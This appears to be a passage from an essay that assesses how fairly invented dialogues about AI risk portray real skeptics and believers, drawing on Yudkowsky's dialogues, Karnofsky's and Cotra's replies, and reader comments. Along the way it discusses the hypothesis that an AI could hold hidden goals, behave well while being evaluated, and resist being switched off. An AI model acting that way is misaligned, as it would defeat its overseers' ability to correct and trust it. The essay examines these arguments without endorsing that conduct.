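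The third step depends on what we mean by passing. If it means fooling judges, an author can fail because his skeptic sounds odd, even if the skeptic makes the full objection. Somin failed partly because his liberal was too calm, which was not a flaw in the arguments. If passing means what Bensinger means by it, correctly describing what skeptics believe and why, the step is much safer. An author who can't do that has probably not voiced their objections, unless he copied them.

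Copying a skeptic's argument from a paper works until the other characters reply. The skeptic then needs answers that the paper may not contain, and the author has to rely on his own understanding. Often the author then makes a mistake that a reader of the Econlib post complained about in political opponents, who take an argument, quietly replace its premises with their own, and then mock the result for making no sense. A character who raises a real skeptic's objection but defends it from the author's premises will look confused.

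The argument seems sound to me for dialogues meant to settle the question, provided that passing the ideological Turing test depends on the substance of what the skeptic says. It isn't an objection to a foil in a dialogue with a narrower lesson, or to a skeptic who merely talks strangely.

### Concessions, missing questions and the last word

Suppose an author has met both standards so far. His skeptic gives the argument about countless programs, and real skeptics agree that it is their argument and that they have no better one. The believer replies that a system with a hidden goal would also behave well on new cases. The skeptic says he hadn't thought of that and gives up.

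Every line here could have come from a real skeptic, including the concession. But many real skeptics would have asked why training would produce a hidden goal, or how a system could have concealed one before it was capable enough to see the need. The believer may have good answers, but readers won't hear them, and some won't realise there was more to ask.

The ideological Turing test doesn't catch questions the skeptic fails to ask, because judges compare only the skeptic's lines with what real skeptics say. Steelmanning does call for the skeptic's best answer to each reply, but an author who considers his own reply decisive will sincerely believe that no good answer exists.

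This is probably how most scripted concessions come about. The author finds a reply convincing, so the character does too. Two readers of Caplan's post noticed a related problem among live impostors. One, a former socialist, said he could state the socialist arguments but would have trouble *selling* them now that he no longer believed them. The other thought that people arguing for a side they reject would sound unconvinced. This lack of conviction would only make an impostor in a chat room sound fake, but it can decide who wins a scripted dialogue.

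Real people seldom give in so easily. David Friedman, commenting on the same post, recalled a conversation from 1964, when he was a Harvard student supporting Barry Goldwater for president. A friendly stranger wanted to know how he could. On one issue after another, Friedman offered an argument that the stranger had clearly never heard and couldn't immediately rebut. The stranger finally asked, tentatively, whether he was defending these positions as a joke. If Friedman had invented the conversation, he could have had the stranger decide to support Goldwater.

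The stranger may have been closed-minded, but a person can reasonably keep a view after failing to answer an argument against it. They may have other reasons for the view, or suspect that somebody better informed could answer. When an invented skeptic gives up as soon as he is stuck, the author has given him no other reasons for his view and no better-informed friends.

Smaller concessions are easier to miss. Halfway through a dialogue, a skeptic may agree in passing that any capable system will want to stay switched on, and the believer may rely on this from then on. The skeptic no longer speaks for readers who would have denied that claim, but keeps objecting to everything else and so seems as stubborn as ever.

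The author also chooses who speaks last. If each speaker has a decent answer to everything the other says, the last speaker will seem to be ahead because no answer follows. One more line for the skeptic might make the same dialogue look like a draw.

MacLeod got around this by writing more books. He told Reason that each novel in his series undermines the others. *The Star Fraction* comes close to explaining events with a conspiracy, and *The Stone Canal* dismisses the idea in a paragraph. Jonathan Wilde, the hero of *The Stone Canal*, spends his life convinced that his socialist parents were wrong, and in *The Cassini Division* he returns to a socialist solar system. The characters in *The Sky Road* think that system should be resisted by any means necessary. MacLeod could let the books contradict each other partly because he hadn't made up his own mind. In the same interview, he said he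 wasn't entirely sure whether an economy could work without markets. Someone who writes a dialogue to warn people about AI has usually made up his mind already, and is unlikely to write a sequel in which the skeptic is right.

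## Portraits of real people: the 2021 dialogue on biological anchors

In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue on biological forecasts, a speaker called OpenPhil represents Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had asked Cotra for her forecast. Yudkowsky published the dialogue in December and by the 23rd had added a link to a long reply by Karnofsky. Cotra answered one point in the comments. Readers can therefore compare OpenPhil's lines with what Karnofsky and Cotra wrote.

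### The report and the cast

In her report, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI with something like today's methods. She began with six guesses, called biological anchors, at how much computation the training would take. One anchor counts the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another counts the computation performed by all brains over the course of evolution leading to humans. She gave most weight to anchors in between, based on training an artificial neural network about as large as a brain. She then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would grow, to estimate when each amount would become affordable. Combining these dates gave the probabilities quoted earlier, along with a chance of almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten. The result depends heavily on her assumptions. *Red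 teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her median dates as 2050 for her best guess, 2040 for her aggressive settings and 2090 for her conservative ones.

Yudkowsky set his dialogue in a series of years from 1988 to 2020. A character called Eliezer argues with Moravec, then the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then "Somebody on the Internet", and finally OpenPhil, while Humbali keeps interrupting. Eliezer objects to all the forecasts for much the same reason. He says brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs doesn't help us estimate how much the other needs. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AI to match people as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts.

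Yudkowsky is fairly open that he made these conversations up. He notes at the start that the real Eliezer was eight years old in 1988 and never said any of this. He labels the speaker of OpenPhil's second speech "Imaginary OpenPhil" and afterwards just "OpenPhil". But he presents the exchange with Kurzweil as real, from a talk in about 2004.

He also separates OpenPhil from Humbali. At the end, OpenPhil asks whether Eliezer is claiming that the foundation argues like Humbali, and Eliezer says, "Good heavens, no!" He had recently met an effective altruist, a member of the charitable movement close to Open Philanthropy, who was puzzled that he didn't shift his views towards the foundation's. Eliezer agrees with OpenPhil that one such person is no reason to blame the foundation. This is a fair disclaimer, and Karnofsky acknowledged it, but it comes only after Humbali has spent pages defending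 OpenPhil's date. One commenter thought the dialogue got much of its force from "an intentionally stupid character", probably meaning Humbali.

### What Karnofsky made of the lines

Karnofsky mainly objected that Yudkowsky had attributed to the report an assumption that Cotra didn't make. After Eliezer describes how people did machine learning in 2007, OpenPhil calls those methods "quaint and archaic" and says that researchers have now found the approach that will very probably produce AGI.

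Karnofsky replied that Cotra's argument doesn't depend on this. He quoted her report, where she wrote that by the time people can afford the route whose cost she estimated, somebody will plausibly have developed transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route".

Karnofsky used the forecast to argue that AI would probably arrive by a certain time, not that it would arrive by the method in the calculation. He calls this bounding a date as opposed to pinpointing it. A woman who knows she can walk home in two hours can say she will probably be home within two hours without predicting that she will walk, since she may get a lift. The bound is soft because the road may also be flooded. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* had already addressed people who saw no value in the method. In it, Karnofsky agreed that the method had most of the weaknesses they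 pointed out, but he still found it useful.

Yudkowsky's misreading is understandable, because Cotra did base her calculation on current methods. Karnofsky's account also simplifies the report a little. Cotra gave reasons why her dates might be too late, such as cheaper routes to transformative AI, and reasons why they might be too early. Some of her technical advisers still thought her probabilities were too low. She ended by treating the result as "a rough central estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive. OpenPhil's line giving the report's median as 2050, with wide intervals on both sides, is therefore accurate, and Karnofsky didn't dispute it.

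Karnofsky did dispute what OpenPhil says next. Eliezer brings up the writer Charles Platt's joking law that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. OpenPhil grants that "we unwittingly chose literally exactly the median that Platt predicted" and asks only whether that is enough to dismiss the work. Karnofsky thought past forecasts fit the law less well than Yudkowsky implied. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read the same analysis and expected transformative AI within 15 years. He would not have made OpenPhil's concession, which is easy to miss because it comes in the middle of a protest.

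OpenPhil also says that Moravec's forecast, and one Yudkowsky made at nineteen, were such obvious underestimates that both men may have been "motivatedly credulous". Karnofsky denied that he or Cotra thought this. He wrote that in 1990 they would have given a later date than Moravec, but mainly out of general caution, and that he considered Moravec's forecast impressive for its time. OpenPhil's scorn also fits badly with Cotra's report, in which she took seriously the possibility that one human lifetime's worth of computation would be enough.

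Karnofsky also rejected OpenPhil's opening speech, in which the foundation announces a "Very Serious report" that its leadership takes "Very Seriously". Open Philanthropy had posted the report on LessWrong as a draft for comment, in several Google documents, and he said the foundation never pushed people to treat it as more than that. He has a point, though Astral Codex Ten remarked that this "informal" document ran to 169 pages and would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. One commenter defended the joke, arguing that readers mistake formal prose for rigour even when the writer has hedged.

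When OpenPhil asks for credit for listing the ways its estimate could be wrong, Eliezer says that all the alternative calculations will probably make readers trust the estimate more. Raymond D quoted this passage to Karnofsky and asked what the report was meant to achieve. Karnofsky answered that it was a tool for making arguments about dates more concrete. He said it had made him expect AI later, because it weakened some arguments for early dates, and that it may have made other people expect it sooner.

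OpenPhil comes close to Karnofsky's own view in asking whether the calculation doesn't "at least provide a soft upper bound" on the computation needed. Karnofsky wrote that this was the only part of the dialogue he could find that addressed his argument. Eliezer replies that the method might not work at all, and that a much larger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would probably stop improving before long. Karnofsky disagreed but accepted that the point was open to dispute. He complained that Yudkowsky had spent so little of the dialogue on the point.

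### The answer Yudkowsky could not predict

Karnofsky did not address the point where Yudkowsky left OpenPhil's answer blank. OpenPhil says that better algorithms halve the computation a task needs every two or three years, and Eliezer applies this to the past. From 2006 to 2021 there would have been five to seven and a half halvings, a factor of between 32 and about 180, and he uses 50. If the rule is right, he says, people should be able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power. He finds this absurd, since the techniques of 2006 barely included deep learning. OpenPhil protests that its view does not imply this and that its model "does a great job of retrodicting past reality". When Eliezer asks how, Yudkowsky writes a placeholder in place of OpenPhil's answer.

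One commenter tried to fill the gap by guessing that Cotra would say the halving rate was an average, so some tasks would have improved much faster than others.

Cotra gave a different answer, saying that everything depended on what it means to need a certain amount of computation in a given year. In her definition, a team of good researchers about the size of the one behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, gets as much money as it wants and two to five years to work on the task. The computation required is the amount the team would buy under its best plan. She called this definition convoluted, but said it was the best she had found in about ten hours of thinking.

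Her team can therefore invent new techniques, which Eliezer's test forbids. OpenPhil is right to protest that Eliezer has misapplied the model. But Cotra didn't boast about how well the model fits the past. She said that such a team could have matched GPT's performance a couple of years earlier with "somewhat more" computation, and AlphaGo's several years earlier with "significantly more", though she wasn't sure of the ratios. Cotra's answer was more modest than the invented one, and it was harder to dismiss because it explained what Eliezer's test got wrong.

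Readers raised a similar problem with the date of 2010 that Yudkowsky gave his Moravec. One reader quoted the real Moravec as predicting that a ten-million-dollar supercomputer would have enough computing power before 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer by 2030. The reader took this to mean that AI would transform the world between those dates. Another found a heading in *Mind Children* where Moravec forecast human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, the date of some of the later quotations, but the passage in *Mind Children* is from 1988. One critic added that Yudkowsky often described the views of living people whom the critic could ask, and "does not in fact do a good job".

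### Did Karnofsky understand Yudkowsky?

Some commenters made the reverse complaint, that Karnofsky had missed Yudkowsky's main point. One, who had spent time "reverse engineering" the dialogue, took Yudkowsky to be saying that evolution and human researchers search for designs in fundamentally different ways. Anyone who uses one to predict the other must therefore first show that the two searches are connected, which, on this reading, Karnofsky had only assumed. Karnofsky answered that he was making a weaker claim, that people will probably need no more computation than evolution did, and that the differences between the two don't refute it.

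Karnofsky tried to be fair. About half of his post was quotation, because he had often been surprised by how badly people describe the work they criticise. He guessed that Yudkowsky had his own reasons for expecting AI early and was partly reacting to people like Humbali, who kept telling him to revise his view. He also took the comparison with 20 watts seriously, and wrote that he would be interested in a power-based forecast if AI systems improved steadily as they used more power and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption.

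But Karnofsky couldn't see the central claim from Yudkowsky's side. Eliezer dismisses an estimate that evolution used about 10^43 operations to produce human brains as "just not a relevant fact". Karnofsky wrote, "It's hard for me to understand how it is not a relevant fact". Hannon's standard asks us to see how a view looks sensible from the inside, and by that standard this is close to an admission of failure. Karnofsky also said he was leaving aside what some readers called the "meta-level core thing", a broader lesson about how people fool themselves with methods that sound rigorous.

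So he probably couldn't have passed as Yudkowsky on that broader lesson, and it is hard to say who could. One admirer wrote that every attempt to express the lesson briefly had failed. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought the argument depended heavily on whether Platt's law was true, while another reader, Adam Shimi, called the law probably the least important thing in the post. Caplan said his test works badly for highly idiosyncratic views, and Yudkowsky wrote in the dialogue, "I still largely see myself as walking alone now", so there may not be enough people who share Yudkowsky's view to judge an impostor.

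Karnofsky had less need to pass the ideological Turing test because he quoted Yudkowsky instead of writing lines for him. A critic who quotes can still misunderstand, but readers can see the opponent's own words. Readers of the dialogue who hadn't read Cotra's report had only Yudkowsky's version of it.

### Judging the portrait

The question here is whether Yudkowsky represented his opponents well, which doesn't depend on who was right about the dates. (Looking back in 2026, Astral Codex Ten found that most of the report's contested assumptions had held up, though its central date had not.)

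Nobody ran a blind test on OpenPhil's lines, so we can only apply Bensinger's version of the ideological Turing test and ask whether the lines describe what the foundation's staff believed and why. Many do, including those on the median, the wide intervals and the soft upper bound. But the OpenPhil character's argument relies on current methods lasting until AGI arrives, while Cotra had explained why her estimate could be useful even if they didn't. This was one of her main reasons for trusting the estimate, so the portrait fails the test on an important point.

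Karnofsky is an imperfect judge, because he knew who had written the lines and was defending his own foundation. But he knew the material well enough to have summarised it for the public in *Forecasting transformative AI*, and he backed his main objection with passages that anyone can look up. Somebody at the foundation may have been as sure of deep learning as the character OpenPhil is. However, Yudkowsky had agreed that one effective altruist's mistake shouldn't count against Open Philanthropy, and by the same rule an overconfident colleague's view shouldn't count against Cotra's report.

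Karnofsky complained in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled them. The character OpenPhil might not have satisfied him, since it works better as a steelman than as a portrait. It wins a point that nobody had made Yudkowsky concede. Eliezer claims both that the report's date is predictably too late and that it isn't even a soft upper bound. OpenPhil replies that he has to choose. If the route to AI whose cost the report estimates would work, AI should arrive by that date or sooner. If it might not work, AI could arrive later, and nobody can say in advance that the date is too late. Eliezer answers, "there's some justice to that, now that I've come to write out this part". He revises his position to say that we can learn very little from the estimate and that, separately, his own model suggests earlier dates. Writing the opponent's side seems to have improved Yudkowsky's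 argument, which is what steelmanning is supposed to do.

But OpenPhil never makes the best case for the soft bound, which is that a limit too high to reach can still be evidence about when AGI will arrive. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply imagined that every government bans AI experiments that use more than ten times the computation of today's largest, and that somebody then proves a hundred times would be enough for AGI. Nobody will be allowed to use that much, but we should still expect AGI sooner than before, because if a hundred times is enough, ten times may also be enough after more research.

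Another commenter put rough numbers on this. If we know only that the computation needed lies between today's level and an upper limit 20 powers of ten higher, and we spread our belief evenly across the powers of ten, each gets a 5% chance. If the limit were 40 powers of ten higher, each would get 2.5%. The closer limit therefore doubles the chance that the next tenfold increase will be enough.

A critic replied that people often find ways to make a program ten times more efficient, but almost never ten billion times more efficient without switching to a different kind of program, to which the old limit no longer applies. This is a serious objection, and close to Eliezer's own. A steelmanned OpenPhil would have made Eliezer state it, then answered with Cotra's already published point about routes that need less compute.

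## Composites and foils: Pat Modesto, Trapaucius and a spoof paper

Karnofsky could answer the character OpenPhil because he had co-founded the organisation it stood for, but nobody can answer for Pat Modesto in the same way. To judge such a character, a critic has to find real people with a similar view, and in Pat's case some of them appeared in the comments.

### Pat Modesto's odds

In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky puts Pat in a park in 2010, where Eliezer is writing Harry Potter fan fiction with a character who is meant to be truly rational. A masked Stranger, who is really Eliezer from 2014, says that by then the story will have the most reviews of the 500,000 or more Harry Potter stories on fanfiction.net. Eliezer gives himself about a 10% chance of doing at least that well. Pat gives him 0.1% and thinks that is generous.

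Pat reaches his estimate by writing off 90% of the stories as bad and 90% of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000 rivals. He grants Eliezer a place in the top tenth of those, which gives him one chance in 500, then halves that because other websites have better stories. He also points out that Eliezer has never written Harry Potter fan fiction, hasn't consulted any of its leading authors and can't name any of its awards. When Eliezer says he has reasons that he can't yet explain, Pat replies, "Valid evidence should be communicable between people." He adds that crackpots with new theories of physics also claim to know things they can't explain.

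Pat tries a second method. He takes the things that Eliezer says must go right and gives them chances of 80%, 50%, 25% and 50%, which multiply to 5%. Eliezer reasonably objects that the factors depend on one another, that the story could succeed even if one of them failed, and that anyone can make a probability as low as he likes by asking for more factors. But nobody notices that 5% is fifty times Pat's own estimate of 0.1%, a disagreement between his two methods that an able defender of modesty would have seen. Pat hasn't yet allowed for how readers will react, but to get back to 0.1% he would have to give a good reaction only a 2% chance, even if the story came out as Eliezer hoped.

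Some readers recognised themselves in Pat anyway. One saw nothing in the text to suggest that Pat's estimates were poor, and found it "weird to agree so much with a straw man that you wrote yourself". This is about as close to a pass on the ideological Turing test as a reader who knows who wrote the dialogue can give. Another reader, also sympathetic to modesty, complained that Pat was "hedgehog modest" instead of "fox modest", meaning that he applies one big idea to everything. This reader thought a sensible person would lower the estimate because of the record of similar projects, raise it because of Eliezer's knowledge of his own project, and then ask how much each should count. Both readers may be right, since Pat could resemble some modest people and not others.

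In the dialogue, Pat doubts that Eliezer could pass an ideological Turing test on Pat's point of view, and the Stranger smiles and says he would do pretty well. Because Yudkowsky wrote all of Pat's lines, he could hardly fail such a test there.

Pat is weaker as a steelman. Gregory Lewis published "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty" on the Effective Altruism Forum in the same autumn that *Hero Licensing* went online. Lewis argued that on most disputed questions people should give almost no weight to which view they personally find most persuasive, and should adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts. He distinguished between how a question looks to someone personally and what that person should believe all things considered. A researcher can therefore keep developing an unusual idea while admitting, if offered a bet, that other able people think it is wrong.

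Pat never draws this distinction, though it would have helped his argument. Eliezer's most sympathetic complaint is that answering Pat makes him think about himself instead of the book. A follower of Lewis could tell Eliezer to estimate the odds once and then forget about them while he writes. One commenter proposed much the same thing.

Another commenter supplied a better defence of Pat's questions about awards and websites, which Eliezer and the Stranger treat as worries about social rank. The number of reviews a story gets depends partly on whom reviewers admire and what they are used to reading, so the questions bear directly on the forecast. Pat asks early on whether Eliezer knows what this audience wants, but he never uses the point to defend himself.

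### Diagnosing a skeptic who cannot reply

Pat is only loosely a skeptic of AI risk. He laughs at the idea that Eliezer will save the world, but thinks Eliezer could make a useful contribution to AI safety because so few people work on it. Maude Stevens, a second invented doubter who joins them, is much closer to the usual skeptic. She says many researchers already work on the problem, if we count those who study machine ethics or technological unemployment. She and Pat start to quarrel over whether AI safety is harder than fan fiction.

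The Stranger then snaps his fingers, freezing Pat and Maude in time, and explains to Eliezer why they think as they do. He says people have an instinct to stop others from claiming more status than they have earned, so they persuade themselves that the world's experts already have everything under control, because otherwise a nobody like Eliezer might have spotted something important. When time restarts, Maude behaves as the theory predicts. She drops the claim that many researchers are working on the problem, and says that if it were as important as Eliezer thinks, he wouldn't be one of the only people working on it. When Pat suggests that grants may be hard to get, she answers that the funders have rightly judged the work unimportant, and later that they are probably waiting for the right moment.

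C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he became so silly. The Stranger also offers arguments against Maude, and his diagnosis may be true of some people. But neither Maude nor Pat ever hears it, and Maude's retreat is not evidence for it because the same author wrote both.

One reader replied that he asks Pat's sort of questions because helping someone takes resources, and he wants a sign that the person has thought the plan through. Another attributed people's reluctance to fear of loss. Someone who expects a novel to flop nine times in ten may never start it, because failures hurt more than successes please. Bensinger's version of the ideological Turing test requires an account to give people's real reasons, and the Stranger's account fails it for both readers.

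One reader tried to work out what Pat and Maude are right about. The reader recalled a meetup where a scientist criticised science for its unreliable results and bad incentives in front of a newcomer who seemed to believe in psychic energy. The reader kept insisting that science was still our best guess, fearing the newcomer would take the criticism as permission to believe anything. The reader thought most people either trust science as a whole or don't, and that it is better for them to trust it.

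This might be Maude's motive, though the reader admitted that it didn't explain Pat. For Pat, the reader suggested a concern for fairness, that authors who have already done good work shouldn't lose attention to a man who has only promised some. Both motives are more respectable than the one the Stranger proposed, and the reader had felt the first. Neither shows that Eliezer's estimate was wrong.

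### Trapaucius and the harmless fleshlings

*On Fleshling Safety* imitates the style of *The Cyberiad*, Stanisław Lem's book of comic tales about two robot inventors. Yudkowsky's robots are Klurl and Trapaucius. Long ago Trapaucius seeded a planet with a simple molecule that copies itself. By his last visit, the molecule's descendants, soft creatures he calls fleshlings, were making bows and arrows. Klurl fears that they may have become dangerous. Trapaucius expects them to be harmless, and to obey him because he is their ultimate parent. He plans to collect their precious metals.

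The story is an allegory about AI in which the fleshlings are human beings and Trapaucius represents people who expect AI to do what its makers want. His main arguments all resemble arguments real people have made.

| What Trapaucius argues | Nearest real argument | How the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fleshlings can't multiply 64-bit numbers, so they can't build nuclear weapons. | Language models make childish mistakes, so they are far from dangerous. | Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the models, takes the mistakes as a sign of poor understanding, but worries about other dangers from AI. |
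| They took a million years to get from fire to bows, so expect more of the same. | AI progress will be gradual. | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a smooth curve that becomes very steep, and he takes the risk seriously. |
| A creator decides what its creation is for, so the creation will want to obey. | Machines will have only the drives that engineers give them, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued. | LeCun relies on the engineers' choices, and nobody engineered the fleshlings. |
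| Evolution favours children who heed their parents, so fleshlings will heed him. | Training rewards helpful behaviour, so it gives an AI a reason to be helpful. | Developers choose the training data and can test and retrain the system. |
| The galaxy is normally "a safe and comfortable place". | Predictions of doom have a poor record. | People often averted the disaster because someone worked to prevent it. |

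The fourth argument is the one Yudkowsky most wanted to answer. He told a reader that some effective altruists still reason this way and add that training doesn't pick a mind at random. Trapaucius says the same about evolution. Klurl replies that a process can be far from random and still miss a small target. If evolution favours obedience by ten to one over each of 1,000 alternatives that would also keep children alive, obedience has only about a 1% chance. If it favours obedience by a trillion to one over each of ten alternatives, obedience is nearly certain.

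This clearly states what the two sides disagree about, and an able optimist would now argue about the numbers. He might say that training is a very strong preference, because developers supply a huge number of examples and networks usually extend them sensibly. Trapaucius instead says that reality is complicated, and that the complications could well favour him. He has also been drinking, and the share of the metals he expects rises from half to nine-tenths during the trip, so readers can see that his reasoning is driven by greed. Companies that sell AI have a financial motive too, but a skeptic with no stake in them may reason the same way.

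One reader wrote out the case they thought Trapaucius should have made. People who trust a current model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 claim that it learned from human text what following instructions means, that later training taught it to do so, and that this behaviour carries over to new situations well enough for their purposes. They don't claim that obedience is natural to any mind. The reader found a hint of this argument in Trapaucius's joke that, by Klurl's logic, planets might be obeying a million laws other than gravity and ought to fly off into space. Planets do depart slightly from Newton's law, the reader noted, and engineers still used it to reach the moon. An AI that departed slightly from obedience might likewise be safe enough. The reader called the analogy facile and expected Klurl to have an answer, but thought the dialogue never explained why this hope is mistaken.

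Trapaucius passes the ideological Turing test in places. Real optimists would probably accept the fourth argument as a clumsy version of their own, but disown his belief that a creator's wishes determine what a creature wants. He clearly fails the standard of steelmanning, since a commenter improved his case in a paragraph. He works better as a foil, because his mistake of starting from the result he wants and then looking for reasons is real and easy to see. But Yudkowsky told readers that the piece was "best considered as nonfiction with a fictional-dialogue frame", and wrote it partly to change optimists' minds, so its readers could reasonably expect the optimists' better argument.

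### Evidence that the author made up

Yudkowsky himself, in a 2007 post titled "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", criticised people who discuss AI by citing films such as *The Terminator*, as if events in a story had really happened. A real event is evidence because the world might have gone another way, but an author can choose a fictional event whether or not such things are likely. Few people would cite a film as proof, but a vivid scene can still make an outcome feel familiar, and people tend to mistake the familiar for the probable.

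A reader of *On Fleshling Safety* accused it of this fallacy. Klurl suggests that fleshlings might divide up work so that no one of them needs to understand a whole weapon, and that they might listen to their parents out of "love", "imitation" and "respect". When the two robots arrive, they find thousands of nuclear missiles and a species much like the one Klurl described. The reader objected that Klurl's arguments hadn't justified these guesses, and that the story unfairly added evidence for his side by repeatedly making them come true.

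Another reader replied that Klurl mostly argues that Trapaucius is overconfident, so Klurl's examples only have to be possible. Yudkowsky picked true examples because readers already know they are possible, whereas made-up ones would have been fictional evidence. This reader also compared a story in which a man prays and wins the lottery with one in which a man who can't build a table takes a woodworking class and then builds one. Only the first misleads, because classes usually help and prayers seldom win lotteries. Whether a plot is fair therefore depends on how common its outcome is in reality, so people who disagree about AI will also disagree about the plot.

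The second reader seems right about the weapons argument. Real people built nuclear weapons without multiplying huge numbers in their heads, and this refutes Trapaucius whoever tells the story. But one species shows only that this can happen. As another commenter pointed out, if someone seeded many Earths, perhaps very few would produce a technological civilization. Klurl needs more than a possibility, because he insists on rushing to the planet and paying for the ship's defences. He defends this with a proverb about never taking small risks, but the first reader recalled that Yudkowsky has mocked people who rest the case for worrying about AI on a tiny chance of disaster.

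The two readers also disagreed about whether a simple change would have fixed the problem. A third commenter suggested letting Klurl guess wrong, complaining that "love" and "respect" are more or less right and that an alien should have come up with something sillier. A few bad guesses would have shown readers that Klurl didn't know the answer either.

The ending favours Trapaucius. The machines' unknown rulers had made him bury a device in a mountain, and it destroys life on Earth before people can build a dangerous AI, so Klurl's precautions were unnecessary. One reader noticed that Trapaucius was right to claim his galaxy was safe, but for reasons he knew nothing about. Like the missiles, this ending is not evidence about our own world.

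Pat's defeat is different because *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a real story and did become hugely popular. If someone had recorded Eliezer's 10% and Pat's 0.1% in 2010, the story's success would have favoured Eliezer's estimate by a factor of 100. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew the result, and a writer whose story had flopped would have been very unlikely to write it. Suppose 1,000 writers had the same hopes, and one of them would write such a dialogue if any succeeded. The chance of at least one success is 63% on Pat's estimate and nearly 100% on Eliezer's, so the dialogue's existence would favour Eliezer's estimate by a factor of only about 1.6.

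### A spoof with no characters

Just before April Fools' Day in 2017, Ben Garfinkel and eight co-authors posted "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". Several of them worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI. The paper gives seven arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a human. Each mirrors an argument people have made against the possibility of machines more intelligent than humans, so the paper presents the views of invented skeptics without creating characters to voice them.

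One of the spoof's seven arguments is that "larger than a human" has no clear meaning, since a thing can be taller than another and yet weigh less. This parodies the claim that intelligence has no single scale. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, made that claim in the magazine a few weeks after the spoof appeared. His essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", argued that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea. The spoof prompts readers to think of a lorry, which is bigger than a person in every dimension, and to infer that a machine could likewise surpass people in every kind of thinking that matters. Kelly's reply is that kinds of thinking trade off against one another, so no mind can be best at all of them. The parody can't capture this reply, because height and weight don't trade off in this way.

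Another of the seven arguments is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. This copies a hopeful argument about chess. The former world champion Garry Kasparov described a 2005 tournament in which people working with computers beat strong computers playing alone, and others concluded that human judgement would always add something. The spoof shows that even if the pair always beats the machine, the machine may still far exceed the human. Its argument is also stronger than the original, because a person always adds weight to a machine but may add only mistakes to a very strong chess program.

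We could give the spoof an ideological Turing test by changing "large" back to "intelligent" and showing the result to people who doubt that machines will surpass us. Kelly might well accept the sentence about dimensions as his own but object that it leaves out the rest of his case. The spoof can hardly pass as it stands, because the joke works only if readers see through it at once. It isn't a steelman either, since it uses the barest form of each argument. That is reasonable, because the spoof is meant to show that a pattern of argument must be faulty if it also proves that lorries are impossible. An opponent can answer this only by naming a relevant difference between size and intelligence, as Kelly can.

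The parody misleads readers who take it as an answer to doubts about AI risk in general. All seven arguments concern whether machines could surpass us, so it leaves out skeptics who expect that to happen but see no reason why the machines would have bad goals.

### Believers written by skeptics

Skeptics invent believers too, though much less often in full dialogues. The reader who accused Yudkowsky of cheating wrote a short dialogue to make the point. Twoicus worries that a random device will display the number 8,888,888,888. Oneicus gives worse and worse reasons why it won't, and Twoicus dismisses each one. The device then displays 8,888,888,888. A third character objects that refuting someone's silly reasons is no basis for expecting one particular number.

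This is a fair and funny criticism of Klurl's lucky guesses, but as a portrait of believers it gets their argument backwards. Twoicus fears one outcome among billions, whereas Klurl fears everything outside one small target and argues that there are too many alternatives to obedience. Believers would disown Twoicus's reasoning. The author may not have meant him to stand for believers in general, and may not even doubt that AI is dangerous, but a newcomer who met only Twoicus would think that worry about AI has no basis.

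Another reader reversed Yudkowsky's complaint about effective altruists. Someone might argue, the reader wrote, that training an AI to predict text gives it a reason to develop the very motivations "that I FEAR", and that training doesn't pick a mind at random. This believer is more realistic than Twoicus, because some believers do expect training on long tasks to produce systems with steady goals. The mockery also shows that they need to explain why training should produce the motives they fear if it can't be trusted to produce the ones developers want. A believer would answer that his argument doesn't depend on any particular motive, because nearly any goal gives a system a reason to gain resources and stay switched on. The parody leaves out this step, which is the one believers rely on most.

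The web developer Maciej Cegłowski wrote a longer version in his 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He sets out the believers' case as a list of premises, in roughly the order a believer might use: minds are physical, many kinds of mind are possible, intelligence can go far beyond the human level, computers work fast, and a clever machine could improve itself. He gives the conclusion as a monster's roar, and then attacks the premises.

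A reader of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the case widely known, would probably accept most of the list. The list explains how a machine might become very clever much better than it explains why that machine would be dangerous, and it has the roar where a believer would want a careful argument about goals. So Cegłowski might pass on the first half of the case and fail on the second. Like the Stranger in the park, he then asks what sort of person someone becomes by believing all this. His answers include grandiosity and a substitute for religion. Some believers may fit the description, but like Pat and Maude they had no chance to reply.

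## How a reader can check an invented skeptic

Readers can test an invented skeptic in four ways. The first takes only an evening of searching. The next two need other people's help, one from a few people and the other from several dozen. Asking a language model is quickest, but it comes last here because its answers are hard to trust until someone has checked them another way.

### Trace the objections, then count them

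A reader can start by writing each of the character's objections as one plain sentence, then looking for a named skeptic who published the same objection before the dialogue appeared. If the search succeeds, at least one real skeptic has made the objection.

The reader then lists the main objections of real skeptics and counts how many the character voices. The share voiced is the character's coverage. A character can do well on one count and badly on the other. For example, an author could copy all ten of the character's lines from one person's blog and still leave out what other skeptics care about.

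It helps to finish the list before rereading the dialogue, because people who have just read it tend to remember the objections the character makes. Splitting one objection into three also changes the score, so two people should make their lists separately and compare them.

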